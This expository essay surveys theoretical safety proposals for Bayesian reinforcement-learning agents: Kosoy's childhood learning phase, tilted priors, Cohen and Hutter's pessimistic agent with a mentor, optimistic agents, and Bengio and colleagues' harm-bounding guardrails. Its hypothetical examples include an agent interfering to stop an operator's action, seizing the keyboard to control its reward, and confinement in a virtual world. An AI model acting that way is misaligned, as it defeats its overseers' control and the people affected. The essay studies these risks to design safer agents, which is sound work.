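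In the discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post about the theorem, a reader asked why not simply aim for Bayes-optimality if asymptotic optimality gets agents killed. The reply was that it is hard to say much about how far a Bayesian agent will explore, because this depends entirely on its prior, and almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior. A Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but that balance may still be wrong.

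The objection is right that the agent calculated correctly, given the weights. But the comparison with 300 agents assumes that the weights match how often such buttons give reward, and the Solomonoff prior doesn't ensure this. The odds of 2 to 1 came from a one-bit difference in program length, which another reference machine could reverse. A designer who knows that the button ends all reward can therefore call the press a mistake, even though the agent could not have known this.

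The agent would also benefit from the designer's knowledge by the measure of its own prior. At odds of 2 to 1, reliable information about the button raises the agent's expected value from 2/3 to 5/6, so it would give up anything worth less than 1/6 to get this information before choosing. If the designer has the information and can convey it in a form the agent understands, leaving the agent with a blank prior is a poor choice even when judged by that prior.

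## Letting the agent learn before it acts

A designer who knows which button is fatal can build that fact into the agent's prior. Doing the same for everything people know about the world may be very difficult, so in *Agents with Cartesian childhood and Physicalist adulthood* (2014), Kosoy suggested letting the agent learn these things itself before it has any power to act. In her design, a learning machine watches the world and writes a program, and the operators choose when this program takes control.

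### Creatures that reward a string of zeros

The proposal began as a fix for Kosoy's second metric, which scores a program by how well its imperfect copies do in the physical universe. She wanted high-scoring programs to find the right model of their universe, whichever reference machine set the weights. Her counterexample is a universe of Snarks, who produce a huge amount of utility when they see a robot whose machine code is all zeros. They eat any other robot and produce a huge amount of negative utility. A reference machine can give this universe almost all the weight, and the string of zeros then gets the highest score, although it is "everything but intelligent".

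Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, the Snark universe has a weight of 0.99, and a universe without Snarks has the other 0.01. The zeros score 1 in the Snark universe and 0 in the other, while a capable program scores 0 and 0.8. Their weighted totals are 0.99 for the zeros and 0.008 for the capable program. No program does well in both universes, because the Snarks react to the code before the program has done anything.

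This is worse than an AIXI with a dogmatic prior, because a string of zeros has no hypotheses to update. The AIXI still considers every hypothesis and would change its behaviour if it received the right evidence.

In Kosoy's metric, the physical universe and the ideal universe, where the hardware never fails, are drawn from separate priors. She treats the prior over physical universes as part of the utility function, and the operators can specify that prior's reference machine on the device that stores the utility function. But the prior over ideal universes can still be badly biased, and this prior determines where in the physical multiverse the agent's copies appear.

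### A child machine and an adult machine

Kosoy's remedy is to split the hardware into a child machine and an adult machine. The child receives the same inputs as the adult and can also read at least the adult's outputs, but it has no outputs of its own and can only write to a "template memory". At the end of childhood, which the operators determine, the hardware copies the contents of this memory into the adult machine, which runs them as its program.

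The metric now scores a program $q$ for the child machine:

$$I(q) = \mathbb{E}_{H_X}\Bigl[\,\mathbb{E}_{H_Y}\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}_L[\,U(Y, E_u(X)) \mid Q(X, t(X)) = Q^*(X; q)\,]\,\bigr]\,\Big|\, N\Bigr]$$

| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| $H_X$ | A random program that computes the ideal universe $X$, which contains both machines |
| $N$ | The rules of the hardware, including the copying at the end of childhood, which $X$ has to obey |
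| $t(X)$ | The step at which childhood ends |
| $H_Y$ | A random program that computes the physical universe $Y$, written for the reference machine specified in storage |
| $E_u(X)$ | The program for the utility function, also in storage |
| $Q(X, t(X))$ | The contents of the template memory when childhood ends |
| $Q^*(X; q)$ | What those contents would be if $q$ had run on the inputs that the child receives in $X$ |

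As in the earlier metric, $\mathbb{E}_L$ is the expected utility under limited logical reasoning, given the assumption after the bar. That assumption concerns only what the child writes, so two child programs that always write the same thing get the same score, and Snarks can't favour one of them for its code. The child is a Cartesian agent because its score ignores the side effects of its computations and any damage to its hardware. Kosoy calls the adult "physicalist" because its score includes everything that happens when its program runs in the physical universe.

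The Snark example shows how the split helps. A child that always writes zeros scores 0.99. A child that watches first, then writes zeros if it sees Snarks and the capable program if it doesn't, scores 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.998. Watching loses nothing in the Snark universe, so it raises the score however little weight the other universe has. But the child must be able to find out before childhood ends whether there are Snarks. If both universes provide the same inputs until then, it has to rely on the weights, and it writes zeros.

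A child without outputs sees only what happens without its intervention, so Kosoy suggests that the adult machine run a "demo" program during childhood, which uses the output channels in various ways and lets the child see the results. This moves the danger of irreversible mistakes from the child to the demo. For example, if Snarks exist, they will eat a robot running a demo that outputs anything other than zeros.

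Kosoy thought a child would be less dangerous than an adult AI because it has no output channels and, being Cartesian, cannot make any. One risk she saw was that the child's memory might contain a program that compels anyone who reads it to run it. As a precaution, she proposed confining both the child and the adult to a virtual world and choosing a prior that favours this world so strongly that the AI has no reason to infer the real one. This deliberately gives the AI a bias too strong for the evidence to correct, which is the same fault the childhood stage is meant to repair. An AI confined this way would be poorly prepared to act outside the virtual world.

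Kosoy did not prove that the new metric depends only weakly on the reference machine, though she said such a theorem would be very valuable. A reader asked to see the calculation for a real device such as a thermostat. Kosoy answered that the calculation was very complicated, partly because the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable and partly because she wasn't sure anyone had found the right definition of logical probability.

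### Overriding the agent's actions

About a year later, in a discussion with Dai about the dogmatic prior, Kosoy described a simpler version, the pure learning phase. The operators override the agent's controls and make it produce many different outputs, so that it sees their results. This can correct Dai's agent in one step, because a single reward after any output other than "I am stupid" refutes its hell-world hypothesis.

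Kosoy wanted the agent to learn in a mode with "frequentism-style optimality guarantees" until it passed human level, and then switch to Bayesian optimization. A frequentist guarantee, such as asymptotic optimality, holds in every environment of some class, whatever weight a prior gives it. This order makes sense if operators can repair any damage a weak agent does, but even a weak agent may be able to destroy itself.

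*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* discusses a theorem by Hutter that supports the switch. Suppose an exploration policy produces histories from which an agent can learn to act almost optimally in every environment of the class. Then a Bayes-optimal agent that takes over after a long enough history of this kind also acts almost optimally. AIXI draws the right conclusions from such a history, but its own actions may never produce one.

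The thesis also explains why this doesn't settle when to switch. An agent could explore until step $t$ and then maximize reward, but $t$ must be late enough for the agent's value to be close to the best attainable. To be certain that it is, the agent would have to know the true environment. So would the operators, even though they know more than the agent does.

Some environments also change after exploration ends. In one of the thesis's examples, a path to higher reward opens at an unknown step, and the agent can discover it only by taking a sequence of unrewarded actions. A learning stage of 1,000 steps can't reveal a path that opens at step 1,001. Orseau called AIXI's tendency to stop exploring the "good enough effect". *AIXIjs* explains that BayesExp avoids this effect because it explores again whenever it expects to gain more information than a set threshold, and that threshold falls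 toward zero.

What an agent does during training matters as much as how long it trains. It could choose its actions by maximizing expected information gain, the expected reduction, in bits, in its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. If the odds are 2 to 1 that a lever gives reward, one pull that settles the question yields about 0.92 bits. Watching a fair coin flip yields none, because every hypothesis assigns the same probabilities to heads and tails. An agent that sought unpredictable percepts would prefer the coin, because each flip has a full bit of unpredictability. But maximizing information gain can also be dangerous. A button that either gives reward forever or ends all reward yields the same 0.92 bits at the same odds, so an agent that seeks only information has as much reason to press it as to pull the lever.

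Operators who know about the button can leave it out. They can also choose tests without relying on the agent's weights. If the true hypothesis starts with a very small weight, the agent expects to learn almost nothing from the test that would confirm it, but an operator can run that test anyway.

### How much evidence training provides

We can calculate how far training shifts the odds between two hypotheses. Let $\mu$ be the true hypothesis and $\nu$ a false rival. After a history $h$ with actions $a$ and percepts $e$, the logarithm of the odds is

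$$\log_2 \frac{w(\mu \mid h)}{w(\nu \mid h)} = K(\nu) - K(\mu) + \log_2 \frac{\mu(e \,\|\, a)}{\nu(e \,\|\, a)}$$

The difference in program length is the shorter hypothesis's initial advantage, and the last term is the evidence. One bit of evidence offsets one bit of length. If the true hypothesis is 1,000 bits longer than its rival, it starts at odds of about 1 to $10^{301}$ and needs 1,000 bits of evidence to reach even odds. Ten more bits bring the odds to 1,024 to 1 in its favor.

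How long this takes depends on how much the predictions differ:

| Truth's probability for a percept | Rival's probability for it | Average evidence per step | Steps to draw level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.152 bits | about 6,600 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.029 bits | about 34,400 |
| Any | The same | 0 | never |

The third row assumes two possible percepts, so the truth gives the other one 0.4 and the rival gives it 0.5.

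At one bit per second, the agent makes up a 1,000-bit deficit in 17 minutes and a million-bit deficit in under 12 days. This supports Kosoy's position as long as the predictions differ. She conceded that a very bad prior would take an extremely long time to correct, so some universal priors are better than others, with no sharp boundary between good and bad ones.

Cohen and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent's belief in a hypothesis goes to zero only if the hypothesis is false or had no weight to begin with. Training therefore won't eliminate a true hypothesis that started with some weight. The difficulty is that a false hypothesis loses weight relative to the true one only when it makes worse predictions about the percepts the agent actually receives.

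Suppose the true hypothesis has two rivals. The first is crude and 1,000 bits shorter than the true one, and training produces evidence against it. The second is only ten bits shorter and makes the same predictions as the true one throughout training. The table gives each rival's lead over the true hypothesis in bits.

| | Before training | After 1,000 bits of evidence against the crude rival | After 2,000 bits |
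| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crude rival | 1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Rival that agrees throughout training | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Before training, the crude rival has practically all the weight. By the end, the other false hypothesis has 1,024/1,025 of the weight, or 99.9%. Training raises the weight of both this hypothesis and the true one, because they make the same correct predictions.

If the rival hypothesis starts making false predictions at a fixed step, the operators can refute it by extending training past that step. But another rival can start later, and writing even step one billion in binary takes only about 30 bits. Longer training never helps against a rival that makes false predictions only when the agent does something the operators never make it do.

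### Dai's world without a sun

Dai asked how the operators would know when they had forced the agent to explore enough. He imagined a prior that gives a large weight to a world just like ours, except that many good things happen if someone blows up the sun. Nothing the operators do in training would count against this hypothesis.

Suppose ordinary life gives a reward of 0.9, while destroying the sun gives 1 forever in Dai's world and 0 forever in ours. If Dai's world is ten bits shorter, as in the table, the trained agent expects 0.999 from destroying the sun, so it does so if it can. The operators could refute the hypothesis by forcing the agent to destroy the sun during training, but the disaster would already have happened. They can show the agent only actions whose consequences they are willing to accept, which excludes irreversible disasters.

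The same gap undermines Kosoy's stronger claim that all universal priors should agree after a long enough learning phase. An agent is guaranteed to learn the value only of the policy it follows. When operators force its actions during training, it therefore learns the value of their policy, but after training it will follow a different one.

We can adapt Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior to take advantage of this by making hell begin at the agent's first deviation from $\pi$ after the operators stop overriding it. This assumes that the agent's percepts show when they stop. During training, the hell version of each environment predicts the same percepts as the ordinary version, so the operators can force any action without changing the relative odds of the two. Once they stop, the agent obeys $\pi$ as long as it expects enough reward from doing so.

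Dai's general objection was that an agent with a good prior already explores as much as it should, so nobody needs to force it. If the prior is bad, forced exploration doesn't help enough, because some hypotheses can survive training and cause a disaster afterwards. Another participant thought it might be easier to choose a good rate of exploration than a good prior. Dai answered that a prior can make an agent explore more after some observations and less after others, which a single rate can't do.

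Kosoy replied that an AI can't immediately use even the right prior. If someone gave an AI a formula for that prior, the AI would at first be uncertain about what the formula implied, and would in effect act on a blurred version of the prior. She concluded that the AI would still need a learning phase.

For example, suppose the right prior gives a button only a 0.1% chance of producing a reward of 1, but deriving this takes a year of computation. Until then, the AI might treat the chance as 50%. If not pressing the button gives a reward of 0.4, the AI will press it based on this rough estimate, although it would leave the button alone if it used the right prior.

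Kosoy's reply answers the first half of the dilemma for any agent with limited computing power, which includes every agent anyone could build. It doesn't answer the half about bad priors, because more computation doesn't help when the prior itself favours Dai's world. The reply also supports giving an AI time to calculate before it acts, which is slightly different from forcing it to explore. An AI that hasn't yet worked out what its prior implies needs that time, and it could use it without anyone controlling its outputs. Exploration may still be useful, since pressing a harmless button can be quicker than calculating what it does.

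At the end of her 2014 post, Kosoy had proposed a stage just for calculation. Before childhood, a "fetus" would receive no outside input and would learn enough mathematics for the later stages, just as the child would later learn about the physical world. Dai was sceptical of this too. He argued that people don't block their senses to learn mathematics, and he thought that an agent that couldn't learn mathematics while handling observations must have a faulty basic design, which its designers ought to fix. Kosoy said that she had not developed the idea and wasn't sure that blocking the inputs was necessary. She added that an AI is in one sense more fragile than a person, because it can modify itself in ways that do irreversible damage.

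Dai allowed that a learning phase would be useful if we didn't know how to define a good prior but did know of a "semi-good" one, meaning one that reliably becomes good after a certain amount of forced exploration. As far as he knew, nobody had proposed such a prior.

Suppose the operators let the agent practise on many buttons with coloured lamps, whose effects they can undo, and it learns that a red lamp means danger. It then meets a new button with a red lamp, and pressing this one would end all reward. "Red means danger everywhere" and "red means danger everywhere except at this button, which pays" fit the training equally well. If stating the exception takes 12 extra bits, the odds are 4,096 to 1 against it, and the agent avoids the new button without having been shown that it is dangerous. But on a reference machine that makes the version with the exception 12 bits shorter, the odds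 are reversed, and the agent presses the button however long it has practised on the others.

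## Giving more weight to some hypotheses than to others

At the new button with the red lamp, the trained agent's choice depended on 12 bits of program length. A designer who doesn't want such a choice to depend on program length has three options. *Conditioning* multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability it assigns to something the designer knows to be true. *Tilting* raises the weight of hypotheses under which cautious acts look best, with or without evidence for them. *Changing the decision rule* leaves the weights alone but has the agent choose by a rule other than maximizing expected value.

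All three can keep an agent from pressing a button. Take the button that either gives a reward of 1 per step or ends all reward. The odds are 2 to 1 that it is good, and the default action gives 1/2 per step. Suppose a warning label appears on 90% of fatal buttons and 10% of good ones. An agent that sees the label changes the odds to 2 × 0.1 against 1 × 0.9, or 2 to 9, and does not press the button. A designer can produce the same odds without a label by multiplying the weight of the fatal hypothesis by nine. The two methods give different results over many buttons. Here 300 agents face one button each, and 200 of the buttons are good.

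| Agent | Good buttons pressed | Fatal buttons pressed | Average reward per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prior, no labels | 200 | 100 | 0.67 |
| Conditions on labels | 180 | 10 | 0.78 |
| Tilted ninefold, no labels | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Judges by the worst case, no labels | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Labels improve the average because they depend on what the buttons do. A tilt in the prior is the same whatever the buttons do, so it prevents good presses as well as fatal ones. The agents in the last two rows both refuse to press, but the tilted agent believes its button has a 2/11 chance of giving a reward, while the worst-case agent still believes the chance is 2/3.

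### Three ways to supply true knowledge

The simplest way to condition a prior is to show the agent data. The designer doesn't have to explain what the data mean.

An innate model covers knowledge that the designer can state but can't supply as a record of observations, such as how the agent's hardware works. Kosoy's first version amounts to conditioning on observations that the designer vouches for.

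The remaining way is to choose a reference machine with physics built in. Suppose the laws of physics take 10,000 bits to write on a simple machine, and a new machine has a 20-bit instruction for them. Every hypothesis that uses these laws becomes 9,980 bits shorter. This includes both "physics, and the button gives a reward" and "physics, and the button is fatal", so the odds between these two stay the same. Building in the laws doesn't test any hypothesis as data would. Legg and Veness considered a range of such machines for their intelligence test. A language like Lisp would favour environments that can be described briefly as lists, and a moderately complex machine might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics.

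The three methods also differ in what happens if the designer is wrong. If the built-in physics is false, the true hypothesis starts 9,980 bits further behind, but it can catch up after 9,980 observations that each provide one bit of evidence. An innate model with a sharp cut-off gives the true hypothesis no weight, so no amount of data can restore it. Kosoy's gradual penalty is much milder.

Kosoy advised putting as much information as possible into the innate model and keeping the machine as simple as possible. She argued that if our sense of simplicity is roughly right, a complicated machine weakens the link between program length and simplicity, which was the reason for using program length. She also expected a detailed model to make the choice of machine matter less, because it leaves mainly long hypotheses. This does not hold for every machine. Under a dogmatic prior, the hell hypotheses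 can fit an innate model of the hardware perfectly and still predict zero reward if the agent deviates from a particular policy.

### Kosoy's condition for learning of a trap in time

Knowledge protects an agent only if it bears on the trap and the agent has it before the fatal act. Kosoy proposed a condition on environments that would ensure this. Let $A_0, A_1, A_2, \ldots$ be a series of learning agents, each more capable than the one before. The environment has to satisfy three requirements:

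- $A_0$ falls into traps at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_0$ per step.
- If $A_0$ runs for $T_0$ steps, with $\varepsilon_0 T_0$ far below 1, and $A_1$ then takes over with everything $A_0$ observed, $A_1$ falls into traps at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_1$.
- The same holds for $A_2$ after $A_1$, and so on.

The chance of ever falling into a trap is then at most

$$\varepsilon_0 T_0 + \varepsilon_1 T_1 + \varepsilon_2 T_2 + \cdots$$

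If each stage lasts 10,000 steps and the rate starts at one in a million per step and falls tenfold with each stage, the bound is about 1.1% in total. If the rate stays at one in a million, the bound reaches 10% after ten stages. The condition is therefore useful only if the agent learns enough in each stage to offset its greater power to do damage in the next.

Kosoy's example of such a series was evolution, then humanity, then individuals or small groups, and perhaps an artificial general intelligence after them. In billions of years, evolution never produced a gene sequence that destroyed all life on Earth, so she suggested that destruction on that scale must be hard to cause. This is weak evidence, since nobody would be here to discuss it if it had happened.

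A critic replied that most species have gone extinct, and that an outcome in which 99% of people die would be unacceptable even if the survivors could rebuild. The critic also doubted that learning by trial and error would have dealt correctly with nuclear weapons or with the CFCs that damage the ozone layer. To explore the present stage fully, people would have to start nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence.

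Kosoy answered that she meant the opposite. People already know from earlier stages that nuclear war is a bad idea, and she wanted to describe the environments in which agents reliably learn such things in time. The critic then raised the case of an agent that is nearly sure nuclear war is bad. If a Thompson sampler gives a 5% chance to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would do good, for example by eliminating other destructive technology for a long time, it acts on that hypothesis in 5% of its rounds. Unless it learns something relevant first, it has a 64% chance of starting a war within 20 rounds.

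The critic didn't object to studying Kosoy's condition but expected that our world doesn't meet it, so an agent that is safe only in environments that meet it would not be safe here. I think this is the main weakness of the proposal.

 Nobody has shown how to check in advance whether a particular environment satisfies the condition.

Kosoy replied to the 5% case that the agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first, because the agent's initial policy loses value much faster if that hypothesis is true. This tilts the weighting against the hypothesis because the agent's present policy would do badly under it, even though no observation counts against it.

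### When a tilt protects and when it misleads

Kosoy turned the idea into a formula. Let $\xi_0$ be an ordinary universal prior. The tilted prior $\xi$ has to satisfy

$$\xi(\mu) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\xi_0(\mu)\,e^{-\lambda R_\xi(\mu)}$$

Here $R_\xi(\mu)$ is the utility that an agent loses in environment $\mu$, compared with the best policy for $\mu$, when it optimizes for $\xi$ and makes occasional random errors. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the tilt, and $Z$ rescales the weights. Because $\xi$ appears on both sides of the equation, the prior must be consistent with the policy it produces.

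A difficulty with this formula is that it can confirm whichever policy the agent has. In the button example, with $\lambda$ set to 4 and the random errors ignored, two priors satisfy it. If the agent presses, it loses 0.5 per step in the fatal world and nothing in the good one, so the tilt lowers the weight of the fatal world. The probability of the good world rises to 94%, and pressing is the right choice. If the agent abstains, it loses 0.5 per step in the good world and nothing in the fatal one, so the probability of the good world falls to 21%, and abstaining is the right choice.

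The critic called the formula a hack because the agent would assume that the environment is kind to it "in a magical fashion", and compared this to assuming that things end up lower than expected instead of having a theory of gravity. A better prior would contain the specific reasons people can avoid many traps. Physical laws are the same everywhere and act locally, most effects of a local action die out, and small things can often serve as models of large ones. If these features are real, favouring hypotheses that have them is conditioning on true knowledge.

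Kosoy found these principles reasonable and added another, that the prior should favour analytic functions. A function is analytic if, roughly, its values in one region determine its values everywhere. A computer program can contain an "if" that changes everything outside the region explored so far, as in "red means danger except at this button". Favouring analytic functions would give such exceptions less weight.

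A designer can also favour caution directly, by multiplying the weight of every hypothesis in which an untried act is fatal. Suppose the factor is 1,000, so the odds that the button gives a reward fall from 2:1 to 2:1,000. Suppose also that the agent can inspect the button safely, using independent checks that are each right 90% of the time. Each check that finds no danger multiplies the odds by nine, so three such checks bring them to 1,458:1,000, and the agent presses the button. The added weight has made the agent check three times before an irreversible act, which is a small loss if the checks are quick and easy.

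If pressing is the only way to learn what the button does, the odds stay at 2 to 1,000. If the button is good, the agent then loses 0.5 per step for as long as it runs. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior skews the weights in this way, with an arbitrary policy in place of the cautious one.

A false belief about danger can also lead an agent to act drastically. Suppose an operator is about to press the button on the agent's behalf, and the agent can permanently prevent this by giving up 0.3 reward per step. At odds of 2 to 1 that the button is safe, the agent expects 2/3 from the press and lets the operator go ahead. After a ninefold tilt toward danger, it expects 2/11, or about 0.18, from the press and 0.2 from prevention, so it interferes.

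Expected value already accounts for the fact that a fatal press loses everything, so the size of the loss alone is no reason to give more weight to the hypothesis that the press is fatal. A designer might do so because a one-bit difference in program length is a poor basis for odds of 2 to 1, or because they care more about the fatal world, which a higher weight can express as well as higher utilities can. Designers can also adjust weights for other purposes, such as penalizing hypotheses that use a lot of memory.

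### Judging by the worst of the likely hypotheses

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, keep the prior and change the decision rule. Their agent ranks the hypotheses by current weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Call this set $\mathcal{M}^\beta$. The agent gives each policy the lowest value it has under any hypothesis in the set and follows the policy for which this worst-case value is highest:

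$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu$$

Suppose the agent gives a weight of 2/3 to the hypothesis that the button is good and 1/3 to the hypothesis that it is fatal. At $\beta = 0.6$, the agent can press the button, because the good hypothesis's weight alone exceeds 0.6 and the agent doesn't consider the fatal one. At $\beta = 0.7$, it has to consider both, so pressing has a worst-case value of 0 and the agent keeps the default.

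| Default reward | Expected value | $\beta = 0.6$ | $\beta = 0.7$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Press | Press | Keep the default |
| 0.9 | Keep the default | Press | Keep the default |

A low $\beta$ can therefore make an agent bolder than AIXI. At 0.6 the agent treats the button as certain to give a reward, so it presses even when it gives up a default of 0.9 by doing so. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the agent acts only on its most likely hypothesis.

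Evidence can still change what the agent does. At $\beta = 0.99$, the agent presses the button only if the odds that it gives a reward are better than 99 to 1. If the odds start at 2 to 1, two clear results from the 90% checks raise them to 162 to 1, and the agent presses.

A pessimistic agent rarely explores, so Cohen and Hutter add an advisor, which they call a mentor, who can choose actions for it. At each step the agent draws a hypothesis and a model of the advisor at random, according to their weights, and calculates the value the advisor would get. It defers to the advisor if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.7, the agent is sure that the advisor would press, and the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The agent draws the good hypothesis with probability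 2/3, and the advisor's value then exceeds the agent's worst-case value by 0.5. The margin is below 0.5 with probability 1/4, so the agent defers with probability 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6.

### The theorem about unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event $E$ that has not happened before. Let $\mu$ be the true environment and $\mu_E$ a copy of it in which the reward is zero forever once $E$ has happened. Write $w$ for the prior weights and $c_E$ for the ratio $w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$. With probability at least

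$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

The agent never chooses an action that makes $E$ happen for the first time, but the advisor may.

The copy $\mu_E$ is another hell hypothesis, and the proof depends on the fact that evidence can't refute it until $E$ happens. Before then, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ predict the same percepts, so the ratio of their weights stays at $c_E$. The weight of the true environment is also unlikely to fall far. The chance that it ever drops to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1/100, and similarly for any other fraction. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ therefore stays in the agent's set, and any policy that causes $E$ at once has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses a policy with a higher worst-case value if there is one, and otherwise defers.

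The result requires several assumptions. The agent's hypotheses must include both the true environment and $\mu_E$. To guarantee this, Cohen and Hutter use the class of all environments that a program can compute within certain limits of time and memory. They also require that a program can recognize $E$ within a related limit. For example, if the class contains everything computable in polynomial time, $E$ must be recognizable in polynomial time. The agent's models of the advisor must include the correct one. True rewards must always exceed some positive minimum, which ensures that the worst-case value is zero only finitely often. The agent also needs far more computing power than any real machine has.

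Designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. But the product $c_E w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$, which is tiny under a blank prior. If that weight is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99999$. If it is $2^{-100}$, $1-\beta$ can be no larger than about $8 \times 10^{-33}$. Cohen and Hutter answer that the advisor could choose the actions for a long initial period, after which the true environment might have a large share of the weight. This can make up for a small $w(\mu)$ but not for a small $c_E$, because $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ agree throughout that period. If adding $E$ takes 30 bits, a 99% guarantee still requires $1-\beta$ to be about $10^{-11}$, however long the training lasts.

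The theorem applies to harmless novelties as well as catastrophes. For example, a very high $\beta$ makes the agent avoid its first use of a safe new tool if the agent could have a twin hypothesis in which that act leads to hell. The same mechanism limits drastic acts of prevention. If the agent has never stopped an operator before, its set may also include a hypothesis in which stopping one leads to hell. Pressing and preventing then both have a worst-case value of zero, and the agent defers.

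In the long run, the agent's policy is at least as good as the advisor's, and the probability that the agent defers to the advisor goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the advisor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, choosing "heads" gives a reward of 1 and choosing "tails" gives 1/2, and the advisor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. Whatever $\beta$ is, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

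Cohen and Hutter also suggest, more tentatively, that pessimism could discourage an agent from seizing control of its reward. Suppose an operator types in the reward. One hypothesis is that the reward is the number entered at the keyboard, and another is that it is the operator's satisfaction. A Bayesian agent might gain by taking over the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent with both hypotheses in its set judges the takeover by the satisfaction hypothesis, which presumably gives it a low value. They call this a plausible motivation and ask for more rigour before anyone relies on it.

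### Optimistic agents

The opposite rule is to act on the most favourable hypothesis that the evidence allows. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, start from a finite list of deterministic environments that includes the true one. The agent picks the environment on the list that offers the highest value and follows the best policy for it. If a percept contradicts that environment, the agent removes it from the list and picks again.

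The agent eventually acts optimally. If the chosen hypothesis is never contradicted, the agent receives exactly the reward it predicts, and no remaining hypothesis, including the true one, offers more. The number of bad steps is also limited. With $|\mathcal{M}|$ environments and a discount factor of $\gamma$, the agent's value is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best attainable for at most

$$|\mathcal{M}|\,\frac{\ln\bigl(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\bigr)}{\gamma - 1}$$

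steps. Values here are unscaled sums of discounted reward, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the maximum is 100. For ten environments and $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit is about 4,600 steps.

If the environments involve chance, a single observation may not rule any of them out. The agent then drops a hypothesis when the probability of the history under that hypothesis falls below $z$ times the highest probability under any hypothesis. With 11 hypotheses and $z = 0.001$, the agent eventually becomes nearly optimal with probability at least 99%.

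Three options show how the decision rules differ. The agent knows only the range of each option's return and considers every value in that range equally likely.

| Range of returns | Worst | Average | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 to 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.85 |
| 0 to 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

A pessimist and an agent that maximizes expected value both take the 0.7 to 0.8 option. An optimist takes the 0.2 to 0.85 option, because it might be the best. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is reasonable when the agent has many choices to make in an unknown environment. An optimist would not try the 0 to 0.3 option, but an agent that explores only to reduce uncertainty might prefer it to the 0.7 to 0.8 option.

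An optimistic agent presses the button as long as any hypothesis on its list predicts a reward for doing so. With a finite list, it doesn't have to keep trying everything forever, as the agents studied by Cohen and colleagues do, but a single press could still be fatal. Sunehag and Hutter recognize this problem and note that an agent could satisfy such bounds by destroying itself.

They therefore consider combining the two attitudes. The agent first rules out every action that leads to disaster under at least one hypothesis, then chooses optimistically among the rest. In the button example, only the default action remains. But if one of two actions leads to permanent maximum reward and the other to permanent zero, and the agent doesn't know which is which, the rule excludes both and the agent has to reconsider them.

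### Bounds on the probability of harm

A designer can leave the agent's way of choosing unchanged and add a guardrail, a separate check that rejects actions whose risk is too high. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask how such a check can put an upper limit on the true probability of harm when nobody knows which hypothesis is true. If most hypotheses predict no danger, a majority vote among them may overrule the true one. If the check instead uses the highest estimate of harm that any hypothesis gives, the true probability can't be higher, because one of the hypotheses is assumed to be true.

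A Solomonoff prior has infinitely many members on its committee, and some of them will predict harm from anything. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider only the plausible ones. Let $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \ldots$ be the current weights in descending order. For a chosen number $\alpha$, the hypothesis in place $n$ counts as plausible if

$$w_n \ge \alpha\,(w_1 + w_2 + \cdots + w_n)$$

If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true hypothesis stays plausible at every step. The highest probability of harm under any plausible hypothesis is then an upper bound on the true probability of harm. The proof again relies on the weight of the true hypothesis being unlikely to fall far.

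At the button, the fatal hypothesis has a weight of 1/3. It is therefore plausible if $\alpha$ is 0.3, which makes the bound on the probability of harm 1, but not if $\alpha$ is 0.4, which makes the bound 0. A 90% guarantee that holds even if the fatal hypothesis is true requires $\alpha$ to be below 1/30.

An easier way to bound the probability of harm is to multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gives to harm, take the highest product, and divide it by $\delta$ times the prior weight of the truth. This bound is often useless. If the truth has a prior weight of 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.05, a single hypothesis that has a weight of 0.01 and gives harm a probability of 1 makes the bound 20, although a probability cannot exceed 1. A simpler result holds when the observations are independent draws from a fixed source: with enough data, the hypothesis with the highest product gives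 harm at least its true probability. An agent that changes its behaviour as it learns does not produce data of this kind.

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten known features, and its average reward is the number of those features that belong to an unknown set. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The agent has up to 25 steps, and the guardrail rejects any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a set limit.

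Over 10,000 episodes, an $\alpha$ near 1 led to few rejections and frequent explosions. An $\alpha$ near 0 made the guardrail reject almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. Intermediate values did about as well as a guardrail that averages the hypotheses. For a 90% guarantee, though, the theory requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.0001, because there are 1,024 possible sets of features, all equally likely at first.

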